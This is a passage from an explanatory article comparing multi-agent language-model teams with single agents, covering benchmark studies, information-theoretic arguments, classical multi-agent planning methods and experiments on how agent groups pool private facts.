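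Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. The extremes reflect how well each task divides. In financial analysis, separate agents could read regulatory news, company filings and reports on operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

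Even in financial analysis, most of the gain didn't require cooperation. Agents working separately improved on the single agent by 57%, about seven-tenths of the gain from a team with a lead agent. Their outputs were joined together without voting or cross-checking, so a better way of combining them might have narrowed the gap.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, but it is only a rough guide. Single agents succeed well above that rate on office tasks, yet peer-to-peer teams gained 5.6% there. They fall below it on command-line tasks, yet teams with a lead agent lost 19.2%. The statistical support is also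 weaker than the paper suggests. The falling return from extra agents does not pass the paper's strictest test, partly because there are only six benchmarks to generalise from. The result that does pass is that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent scores well.

The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent, are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. They don't measure how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, so separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. The amplification figure also didn't significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

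Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict a configuration's success rate. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained almost as much (*R*² = 0.360). Yet the full model picked the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random choice. Both results can hold because ranking five architectures on a familiar kind of task is easier than predicting their exact scores. The 87% applies only to tasks from the same six benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would choose for a new kind of task.

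The budgets were also less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same maximum number of reasoning steps, but the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and the paper gives the same range for tokens. Per token, a single agent achieved about three times as much success as a peer-to-peer team or a team with a lead agent, and five times as much as a hybrid. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, so Kim and colleagues expect a fixed budget to leave each agent too little for its own reasoning when a team has more than three or four agents.

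### Why passing messages can lose information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead compares a single agent with five kinds of team at matched limits of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The questions can only be answered by linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded.

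With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the best team shrank to 0.3 percentage points. Teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that limit was too low for either to reason usefully. At higher limits, debates with Gemini 2.5 Pro often beat the single agent on the harder set of questions.

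Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The information that *C* and *M* together hold about *Y* can be split up in two ways:

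*I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*).

The term *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) is what the messages add for someone who already has the context. It is zero, because the messages were made from the context. The last term can't be negative, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

The messages therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. Suppose four answers are equally likely, and the context identifies the right one but a summary only narrows them to two. An ideal reader would always be right given the context, but only half the time given the summary. More generally, an agent with the full context could do anything a reader of the messages can, by writing the messages itself and then reading them.

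The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real language models often overlook relevant facts in long or confusing text. If a model can use only a degraded version of the context, the theorem no longer guarantees that it has more usable information than a team's messages contain. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3. When they hid 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in stages did better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences gave the team no clear advantage.

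The argument also assumes that the team's messages contain nothing from outside the single agent's context. This fails if a member brings in new facts by searching the web, running a test or looking into another room. Tran and Kiela didn't test agents with tools. The theorem also doesn't account for computation. A debate may help a model notice something already in its context, but only an experiment can show whether debate is a better use of tokens than longer thinking or a vote.

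The thinking-token limits were caps, and agents could stop early. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average when working alone and about 500 in a team that worked in stages. The single agent still did better on average. The team did find some answers that the single agent missed, because it considered about twice as many people, places and other possibilities. On 72 questions the team was right and the single agent wrong, but the reverse happened on 124, often because the team drifted away from the question.

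### How the two studies fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between an 80.8% gain and a slight advantage for single agents comes from what each study measured. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning steps and let agents use tools to find information, while Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens and asked questions without tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the same inequality to show that if every agent in a team has the same evidence, their conversation can't add information about the answer. He suggests teams might still gain when agents have different evidence, when an outside checker rejects bad changes, or when the agents use models that make different mistakes.

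Financial analysis is a case where agents have different evidence, since each agent gathered its own documents. But a single agent with the same search tools could have gathered them all in sequence. The team with a lead agent probably also used more tokens, so its 80.8% gain doesn't show that it would beat a single agent with an equal token budget. The Minecraft result is firmer because the single agent did better with fewer turns.

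Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including part of each of these two. In 356, the team failed to beat a single agent or a set of separate attempts that used no more of the matched resource. In 51, the team beat a baseline with an adequate budget, and the other 109 were undecided. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no gain once the baseline could make several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget. These figures don't describe research on teams in general, because six of the nine studies were designed to question claims about multi-agent systems. The re-examination also left out the finance results from Kim and colleagues, which are the strongest evidence in favour of teams.

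In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, outdated model, debated exam questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% using 13,982. The difference in scores may be due to chance, but the debate clearly didn't help much. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts. Skipping the debate and voting on the first answers would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered the score by less than one point.

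A second test gave each copy only part of the evidence. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote among about 30 separate attempts that used nearly the same number of tokens. Talking seems to have helped, but debate still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing and the 24.8% scored by debaters who received messages about unrelated questions. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using 777 tokens. That agent is the fair baseline unless something prevents one agent from seeing everything.

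### When adding agents beats strengthening one

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory of when it is better to split a budget among many agents. The theory covers yes-or-no questions that agents answer by majority vote. Because each agent can read only a limited number of messages, the agents vote in small groups, and each group passes its result up to another group.

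Let an agent's edge be 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. With an amount of compute *x*, a weak agent's edge is roughly *kx*ᵝ, where the exponent β describes how quickly extra compute improves it. Combining *N* agents multiplies a small edge by about *N*ˢ, where *s* depends on the size of the groups, the reliability of the messages and how often agents make the same mistakes. If a total budget *B* is shared equally, the final edge is about

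*k*(*B*/*N*)ᵝ*N*ˢ = *kB*ᵝ*N*ˢ⁻ᵝ.

Adding agents therefore helps only if *s* > β. For example, three agents with independent mistakes and perfect messages can multiply a small edge by 1.5 by voting. If giving one agent three times the compute multiplies its edge by more than 1.5, the single agent is the better use of that compute.

Unreliable messages can eliminate the benefit. In groups of three, a small edge grows from one level to the next only if fewer than one in six messages arrive with the answer reversed. Above that rate, each level weakens the edge until the final vote is close to a guess. Shared mistakes also lower *s*, because agents that make the same mistake can't correct each other.

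The theory helps explain why some teams fail even when each member is better than chance. It doesn't cover teams whose members do different parts of a job, and the formula for *s* > β no longer applies once the agents are accurate. Liu, Kong and Pei checked their predictions only in simulations that shared the theory's assumptions. To use the condition, a designer would first have to measure β and *s* for the task.

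### A search for software flaws

The design of the comparison matters just as much in practical work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. Another agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws using Claude Mythos Preview and 27 million tokens. Agents working separately with the same model found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

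The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw found and the separate agents used about 310,000, but they searched different places. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only in each project's core code, while the group could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws elsewhere. In the core code alone, Anthropic judged that the two used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

The group found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 that the separate agents found. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only those 12 in common, but running the separate agents as well added only nine flaws to the group's total. The group's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to search. Its members also built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but the experiment can't show by how much. Measuring that would require giving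 separate agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens.

The task also suits a group unusually well, because a flaw one agent misses doesn't spoil another agent's work. A group can do worse than one agent when the agents' work has to fit together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two coding models that performed worse together than one did alone. Anthropic has since released newer versions of the model used in the search.

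### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

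OpenAI's agents took 2.7 million messages and about 88 hours to reach a solution, according to the company's figures listed in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. The agents worked in groups, communicated within each group, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars and used an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-6 Astra.

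The run shows that a very large group can solve a problem of this difficulty, but not that the problem required cooperation. The agents apparently had the same abilities and access to the same information, and one agent could in principle write a proof alone, given enough time and memory.

A single agent might still have been far too slow. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a hundred years at the same speed. But the proof may have needed much less work than that, because many agents may have followed the same dead ends or worked on ideas that played no part in the final proof.

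OpenAI's figures also do not show whether the messages were necessary. If each agent working alone had a one in 3,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent attempts with a reliable checker would succeed 96% of the time. But if the proof depended on combining many partial results, agents that did not exchange messages might never have found it.

No run of a single agent with the same model and total budget is publicly known, nor is a run of 10,000 agents that couldn't message each other. OpenAI also used a new model, so a comparison with earlier attempts couldn't separate the effect of the group from that of a better model. How much of the problem remained to be solved is also disputed. Scientific American reports an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI had heard about his unpublished method and finished the job with a single prompt. OpenAI denies having seen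 his work. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that one agent was enough, because a single prompt can start thousands of agents.

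## Dividing the planning among agents

When several agents share a job, the designer must first choose whether one program makes the whole plan or the agents share the planning. Each task then needs an agent responsible for it, the agents have to reveal enough about their parts of the plan for those parts to fit together, and the team needs a way to repair a plan that fails. Planning researchers developed most of the available methods between 1980 and 2017, and teams of language models now use looser versions of them.

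### Who makes the plan

A central planner collects the goal, the state of the world and a list of what each agent can do. It then searches for a shared plan and sends each agent its part. Kvarnström's *Planning for Loosely Coupled Agents using Partial Order Forward-Chaining* describes such a planner. It builds one sequence of actions per agent and links two agents' actions only where one has to wait for the other. In the divided home, the kitchen robot would have to wait for the mug to reach the hall table, but it could load other dishes in the meantime.

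The survey by Torreño and colleagues gives two reasons to plan centrally. A central planner sends no messages while it searches and can reuse fast software written for single agents. In a 2015 competition, central planners did better than planners that ran as separate programs and exchanged messages. MARC, which merged the team into one transformer agent like the truck-plane, solved about 90% of the problems. PSM, which won the contest for distributed planners, solved about 70% in the central contest.

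A central planner may still divide the problem internally. ADP, which won the central contest, looks for groups of actions that hardly affect each other, treats each group as an agent, and plans for one at a time. It beat several leading single-agent planners, so dividing a problem into "agents" can save time even inside one program.

The main objection to a central planner is that it needs access to every agent's information. The two transport firms in the delivery example may compete for business, and neither wants to show the other its routes and trucks. Unless both trust the same dispatcher, they have to plan separately and exchange only what the delivery requires.

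### Who gets which task

A central planner assigns tasks as part of its plan. Without one, the agents can negotiate. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a procedure modelled on putting work out to tender:

1. An agent with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it. The announcement describes the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
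2. Eligible agents compare the announcement with others they have received and bid for the tasks that suit them.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task.
4. The winner, called the contractor, does the work and reports the result. It can also split up the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too.

Smith used the term "connection problem" for matching agents that have work waiting with idle agents that can do it. Contractors decide what to bid for, and managers decide whose bid to accept. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (Smith, 1980) uses this mutual selection to distribute the parts of a search among processors. No agent needs a complete record of everyone's abilities and workload, and a bidder can quote a time or price without explaining how it will do the work.

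Awarding tasks one at a time can produce a poor overall result. Suppose two trucks bid by travel time and each can take only one job. For job A, truck 1 bids 10 minutes and truck 2 bids 12. For job B, truck 1 would bid 10 and truck 2 would bid 40. If A is awarded first, truck 1 wins it and truck 2 has to take B, for a total of 50 minutes. Giving A to truck 2 and B to truck 1 would bring the total down to 22 minutes.

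The procedure also needs tasks that an agent can bid for. In the delivery example, no agent can get the product made alone, so the factory would have to announce the transport of the package as a separate task. The second firm could bid for it, then announce the trip to the depot as a subcontract. But it would have to bid before knowing whether anyone would bring the package to the depot. The planner MAPR fails on such problems because it gives each goal to one agent and assumes that the agent can achieve it alone. Even a good assignment works only if the winning bidder does what it promised.

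### What each agent reveals

MA-STRIPS, a planning language that Brafman and Domshlak, in *From One to Many*, introduced in 2008, gives a precise account of what agents need to tell each other. A problem in this language is

⟨*P*, {*Aᵢ*}, *I*, *G*⟩,

where *P* is the set of facts that can be true or false, *Aᵢ* the set of actions of agent *i*, *I* the facts that are true at the start, and *G* the facts that must be true at the end. As *Best-First Width Search for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning* (2019) explains, a fact is private to an agent if no other agent can bring it about, undo it or need it. An action is private if all its preconditions and effects are private, and public otherwise. Other agents see only an action's public projection, which leaves out its private preconditions and effects.

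*Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) gives the example of rovers that share sensors kept at base stations. Taking a sensor is a public action because it changes what the other rovers can take. Driving is private, and so are a rover's position and the sensors it holds. So when a rover photographs a rock, the others learn that the rock has been photographed, but not where the rover was or which sensors it had.

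In the delivery example from Torreño and colleagues, the agents know the following:

| Agent | Keeps private | Where it can know the package to be | Its part of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transport firm | Its roads and its truck's position | Two places in its area, its truck, the depot | Take the package to the depot |
| Second transport firm | Its roads and its truck's position | The depot, two places in its area, its truck, the factory | Take the package from the depot to the factory |
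| Factory | Its pending order | The factory | Make the product |

The depot is the only place that both firms know, so the handover has to happen there. All three agents can also see whether the product is finished, because finishing it is their common goal.

In MA-STRIPS, a fact is either private to one agent or visible to all, so a fact that concerns only two agents is visible to the rest as well. If the second firm tells the factory that its truck has arrived, the first firm finds out too. Torreño and colleagues describe a later model in which agents can share a fact with only some of the others.

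Agents can often work out a private fact even when no message states it. Many planners encrypt the names of private facts, but a rival can still learn from the pattern of messages. For example, if a firm offers to make three collections at the same moment, a rival can infer that it has at least three trucks. By 2017, researchers had designed a planner that provably prevents such inferences for some delivery problems, but nobody had implemented it.

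### Why closely connected agents are hard to plan for

Planning can also be split along the division between public and private actions. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (2012) describes a method with two stages. The planner first looks for a sequence of public actions that fit together, such as unloading at the depot before loading there. Each agent then tries to fill in the private actions between its own public ones, such as driving to the depot. If an agent can't, the planner looks for another public sequence.

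Brafman and Domshlak proved an upper limit on the computation this kind of planning needs. The limit grows exponentially with only two quantities, which both measure how tightly the agents are coupled. The first is the largest number of public actions that any one agent has to commit to, in a plan that keeps this number as small as possible. The second, as Zhang and Kambhampati explain, is the tree-width of the graph linking agents that can affect each other. Tree-width measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a chain of agents and 9 for a graph that links each of ten agents to all the others.

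Suppose ten agents each have to choose one of five public actions. If they form a chain, in which each agent affects only its neighbours, a planner can check the 25 combinations for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, or 225 in all. If every agent's choice can affect every other's, the planner may have to consider all 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Longer commitments require many more checks, even in a chain. If each agent has to choose a sequence of four public actions, it has 625 options, and the nine pairs require about 3.5 million checks.

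Adding agents to the end of a chain therefore takes little extra computation, while adding connections or handovers takes much more. The delivery has a chain of three agents and few handovers, so it is easy to coordinate. The limit covers only the computation needed for coordination, and each agent's own planning can still be hard. *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that Planning First, a planner based on this method, was efficient only when the agents were very loosely coupled. The paper also notes that separating public from private actions can save computation even in a team with no secrets.

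### Fitting separate plans together

When agents hardly affect each other, each can make its own plan and a merging step can remove the conflicts. Suppose one household robot plans to leave a mug on the hall table and another plans to fold laundry there. Each plan works alone, but the laundry would cover the space the mug needs. The merging step finds this conflict and adds an ordering condition so that folding starts only after a kitchen robot has taken the mug.

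Merging fails when an agent can't make a useful plan without help. The first transport firm doesn't know where the factory is or what it needs, so it has no reason to take the package to the depot and no plan to merge. Torreño and colleagues conclude that merging suits problems in which each goal can be achieved by a single agent.

Durfee and Lesser's partial global planning (1991) lets agents coordinate before their plans are final. Torreño, Onaindia and Sapena (2015) summarise the procedure in *A Flexible Coupling Approach to Multi-Agent Planning under Incomplete Information*. Each agent makes a local plan and sends it to the others. It merges the plans it receives into a partial global plan, which is its own view of what the group is doing, and uses this to improve its local plan. The agents repeat the exchange until their plans fit together. For example, two vehicle-monitoring stations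 with overlapping areas might find that both plan to analyse the same signals. One could then leave those signals to the other and start on something else.

No agent needs the complete plan, and each can start work before the others have finished planning. But the agents' information can differ while messages are in transit, so two stations might both drop the same signals. A later version separates coordination from each agent's own scheduling, so that agents can exchange more abstract information and coordinate with less effort.

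### Refining one plan together

In the system that Torreño, Onaindia and Sapena built, the agents work on a single plan from the beginning. The plan starts with only the initial situation and the goal. A condition that the plan needs but doesn't yet bring about is called an open goal. Before planning, the agents tell each other which shared facts they could bring about and roughly how many steps this would take. They then repeat four steps:

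1. The agent currently leading picks an open goal.
2. Each agent that can achieve the goal proposes additions to the plan. It has to work out any private steps itself, but it can leave public conditions open for others.
3. The agents exchange their proposals, with private details hidden, and score them.
4. They vote for one proposal, which becomes the new plan. The leader breaks ties and then hands over the lead to the next agent.

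If a new action would undo a condition that the plan relies on, the agent proposing it has to move the action before or after the period when the condition is needed. The agents stop when they all confirm that they see no open goals.

For the delivery, this method could take three rounds. The only goal is to make the product, which only the factory can do. The factory proposes to make it, which leaves one open goal that the second firm can see, to get the package to the factory. The second firm proposes to load the package at the depot and unload it at the factory, and works out its truck's route privately. The package now has to be at the depot, so the first firm completes the plan by driving to the package, loading it and unloading it at the depot.

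The second round fixes the handover, because the first firm now learns that someone wants the package at the depot. Nobody has to reveal a road map or a truck's starting position, and the factory learns that there were two trucks only if the shared parts of the plan show it.

Torreño, Onaindia and Sapena compared their system with a single planner on ten transport problems. The joint plans had as many actions and took as many time steps as the single planner's, so dividing the knowledge didn't make the plans worse. But the agents have to exchange proposals in every round, even when they could have worked separately, so merging separately made plans takes less communication for loosely coupled problems.

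### Repairing a plan that fails

A partly built plan can reach a dead end. In joint refinement, the agents keep the proposals they didn't choose and can return to one. In DPGM, another planner in the survey, agents add to the plan in turn. An agent that can't build on what it receives sends the problem back to the previous agent, which must offer an alternative. In GPPP, the agents agree on an outline of public actions before they fill in the private ones. If an agent can't complete its part, they draw up a new outline.

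The same division helps once the work has begun. If a road in the first firm's area closes and its truck can still reach the depot by another route, the firm can change its private actions without telling anyone. If the depot closes, the handover fails and both firms have to plan again. A delay is harder to classify because MA-STRIPS doesn't represent how long an action takes, so a detour that looks private could still make the second truck wait or the factory miss its deadline. Kvarnström's planner handles durations, but Torreño and colleagues noted in 2017 that most cooperative planners didn't, and that few dealt with planning while acting.

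### Planning when agents see different things

So far, actions have had certain results. Real agents also have to act on incomplete observations, and each may observe something different. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), it has the form

⟨*I*, *S*, {*Aᵢ*}, *T*, *R*, {Ω*ᵢ*}, *O*⟩.

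Here *I* is the set of agents and *S* is the set of states. Agent *i* can take the actions in *Aᵢ* and make the observations in Ω*ᵢ*. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. *R* gives the reward the whole team receives, and *O* gives the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent's policy can use only that agent's history of observations. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

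The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations at each step, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories over three steps. If it has two actions, it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies. With a fourth step, it has 30 histories and more than a billion policies.

A single agent can avoid comparing every possible plan by summarising its history as a belief, which gives the probability of each state, and choosing the best action for that belief. In a decentralised team, a belief about the state of the world isn't enough, because the best action also depends on what the other agents will do, which depends on observations the agent hasn't seen.

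Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first presented in 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether a team of two or more agents can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete. For a problem of size n, the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position and must name a tile for it without communicating. They lose a point if they see the same position and name different tiles, or see neighbouring positions and name tiles that don't fit. They also lose a point if they put the wrong tile in the starting corner. To be sure of losing no points, they have to agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid with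 1,024 squares on each side, the game takes only 40 random bits to set up, but the agents need a tiling of more than a million squares.

If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that satisfied the rules for that pair of positions. The problem is hard because each agent must prepare for everything the other might have seen.

Bernstein and colleagues also showed that the problem is just as hard even when the team's combined observations determine the exact state. They added a third agent that sees everything but can neither act nor speak. According to Pynadath and Tambe, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if such a team can communicate freely.

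They argue that free communication helps because it turns a team with one goal into a single decision-maker. At each step, all the agents announce what they have observed. If messages are instant, correct and free, everyone then has the same history. An agent can ignore information it doesn't need, so full sharing can do at least as well as any policy that shares less. The group's combined observations can then be treated as the observations of one agent, and each combination of actions as one action. Each member can work out what that imaginary agent would do and carry out its own part.

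Communication can take time away from the task, as in Bernstein and colleagues' example of two robots that stop pushing a box to talk. Agents with different goals may also have reason to lie or stay silent. Even with perfect communication, planning for a large team is hard because the number of combined actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Pynadath and Tambe also used their model to test STEAM, a set of rules for when team members should communicate. In many settings, the rules led team members to send more messages than was worthwhile. Designers of language-model teams also risk making their agents communicate too much.

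### How language-model teams divide the planning

The most common design has a lead agent and several workers. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a version for research, in which the lead agent splits a question into parts and starts a worker for each. The workers search in parallel, each with its own context, and return short summaries, which the lead agent combines into an answer. This resembles central planning, except that each worker decides how to do its own part and the lead agent sees only what the worker reports.

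The workers' summaries serve the same purpose as a public projection. In one example, a customer-support agent needs an order's status and date. Looking up the order produces more than 2,000 tokens of history, but a separate worker can return only the 50 to 100 tokens the agent needs. Unlike the planners above, a language model has no exact rule for which facts are public, so a worker may leave out something the lead agent needs.

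Anthropic's advice about dividing work fits the theory of coupling. In one of its experiments, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed the same software. They used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself, and lost information at each handover. Anthropic recommends giving closely connected work, such as writing a feature and its tests, to one agent, and splitting work only where the agents need to share little information. For example, different agents can build the front and back ends of a website once the interface between them is fixed. A separate agent can also check finished work, because it needs only the result and the criteria. However, checkers sometimes approve work after only one or two tests.

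In Anthropic's tests, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks, and often took longer despite working in parallel. These are a developer's observations rather than published comparisons, but they agree with controlled tests by Kim and colleagues. In those tests, a lead agent improved results in financial analysis, which is easy to divide, but worsened them in Minecraft.

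Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks, using a Kimi K2 model and keeping the roles and instructions fixed. Average token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they call the efficient size. However, total token use rose with every increase in team size, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the software, so the result doesn't show that eight agents are better than one.

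Wu and colleagues also propose a design in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists, passes on their results and combines them. Specialists contact each other directly only when one's work depends on another's. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, but they need only nine links if everything goes through one of them. In their tests, the design matched existing systems in quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower, probably in part because specialists have to wait for the coordinator.

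A shared task list removes some of that waiting. Someone posts the tasks and the conditions for starting each one, and workers claim them as they become free. This resembles the Contract Net without the bidding, so the first worker to claim a task gets it even if another would do it better. The list has to record each claim immediately, or two agents may start the same task. A shared list works well for many small, independent tasks. There is less evidence for it than for lead agents, and none of the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues compared used one.

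Direct messages are closest to partial global planning and joint refinement. They are most useful when agents discover during the work that they depend on each other, such as when one programmer changes a function that another is using. They use many tokens if every agent reads every message. If ten agents each write 1,000 tokens per round and read all the others' messages, they read 90,000 tokens per round between them. If nine workers instead report to one lead agent, the lead reads 9,000 tokens, and the workers read only what it sends back.

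Full sharing may harm a team of language models even when messages are instant and free. It would come closest to the single decision-maker in Pynadath and Tambe's proof, but that proof assumes that agents can ignore extra information without loss, and language models often can't.

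## Combining what agents know and keeping to what they agree

After agents divide up a plan, they still have to get the facts to whoever makes each decision and keep their promises to each other. They can fail at either task even when they all want the same result. Agents that act for different users may also have reasons to withhold facts or break promises.

The first step depends on pooled reasoning, in which agents exchange observations, conclusions or plans so that each acts on what the others know.

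### How a group can miss what its members know

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups fail when they reason together, using a puzzle called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone in the group has favour a wrong option. The right option becomes clear only when members combine these with the facts that only one of them has.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the puzzle into a test for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that:

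- A bridge over the river leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. The school there is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails.

Each agent also has one fact of its own:

| Agent | What only this agent knows | What it would need to know to see the danger |
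|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | Whether the water will rise |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | How close the river is to the bridge |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | What happened to the truck |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | Where the truck is |

The first two facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two mean there is a fire at the tunnel. North Hill is the only safe choice, because its driveway is still open.

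Suppose the agents vote based on what they know. Agents 1 and 2 each have some reason to worry about the river, so they choose East Town. Agent 3 also chooses East Town, because supplies seem to be on their way there. Agent 4 chooses West City, which already has supplies. East Town wins three votes to one, and nobody votes for North Hill.

Talking may not help, because any of the four agents can bring up a fact they all know, but only one agent can bring up a private fact. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.8, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The group needs all four private facts, since ruling out only the bridge would still leave the tunnel looking safe. The chance that all four come up is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the probability of mentioning each fact is 0.5, the chance is 94% for a shared fact and 6% for all four private facts.

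On three tasks of this kind, 12.5% of people chose correctly before a discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 0.8% chose correctly before a discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% of those that had all the facts. A meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups discuss facts that everyone has much more than facts that only one member has.

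Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Most of the tasks came from GPT-4.1, and the researchers kept only those that its agents usually got wrong when given only part of the facts. The scores therefore measure how groups cope with misleading shared facts, but not how often they arise in ordinary work.

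### Getting the facts into the discussion

Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways to find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to use them. The table shows how often agents chose correctly on 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
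| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When all the facts were shared, both models nearly always chose correctly, so the main problem was that agents didn't share what they knew. Attaching everything to the first message is easy with a dozen short facts but impractical with a thousand documents.

The third arrangement is more realistic, because nobody has to know in advance which facts matter. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

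Simpler remedies improved accuracy less. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, an instruction to share all information raised accuracy to only 46.7%. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised it from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Accuracy was highest after 15 rounds of discussion and lower after 20, though with so few tasks the difference may be due to chance.

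The clearest warning sign is early agreement. Weaker groups chose an option, with messages like "I agree—let's choose East Town", before agents had shared their private facts. In better groups, agents asked for missing facts and pointed out new ones, with messages like "Your point about the dam is new to me."

Sharing a fact doesn't guarantee that the group will use it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model led discussions among people. The participants shared more information, but their decisions did not improve.

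### Computing with scattered data

Facts are harder to use when there are many of them and the answer takes calculation. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 copies of a language model. The copies could communicate by direct message, broadcast or shared files, and each had to give the complete answer.

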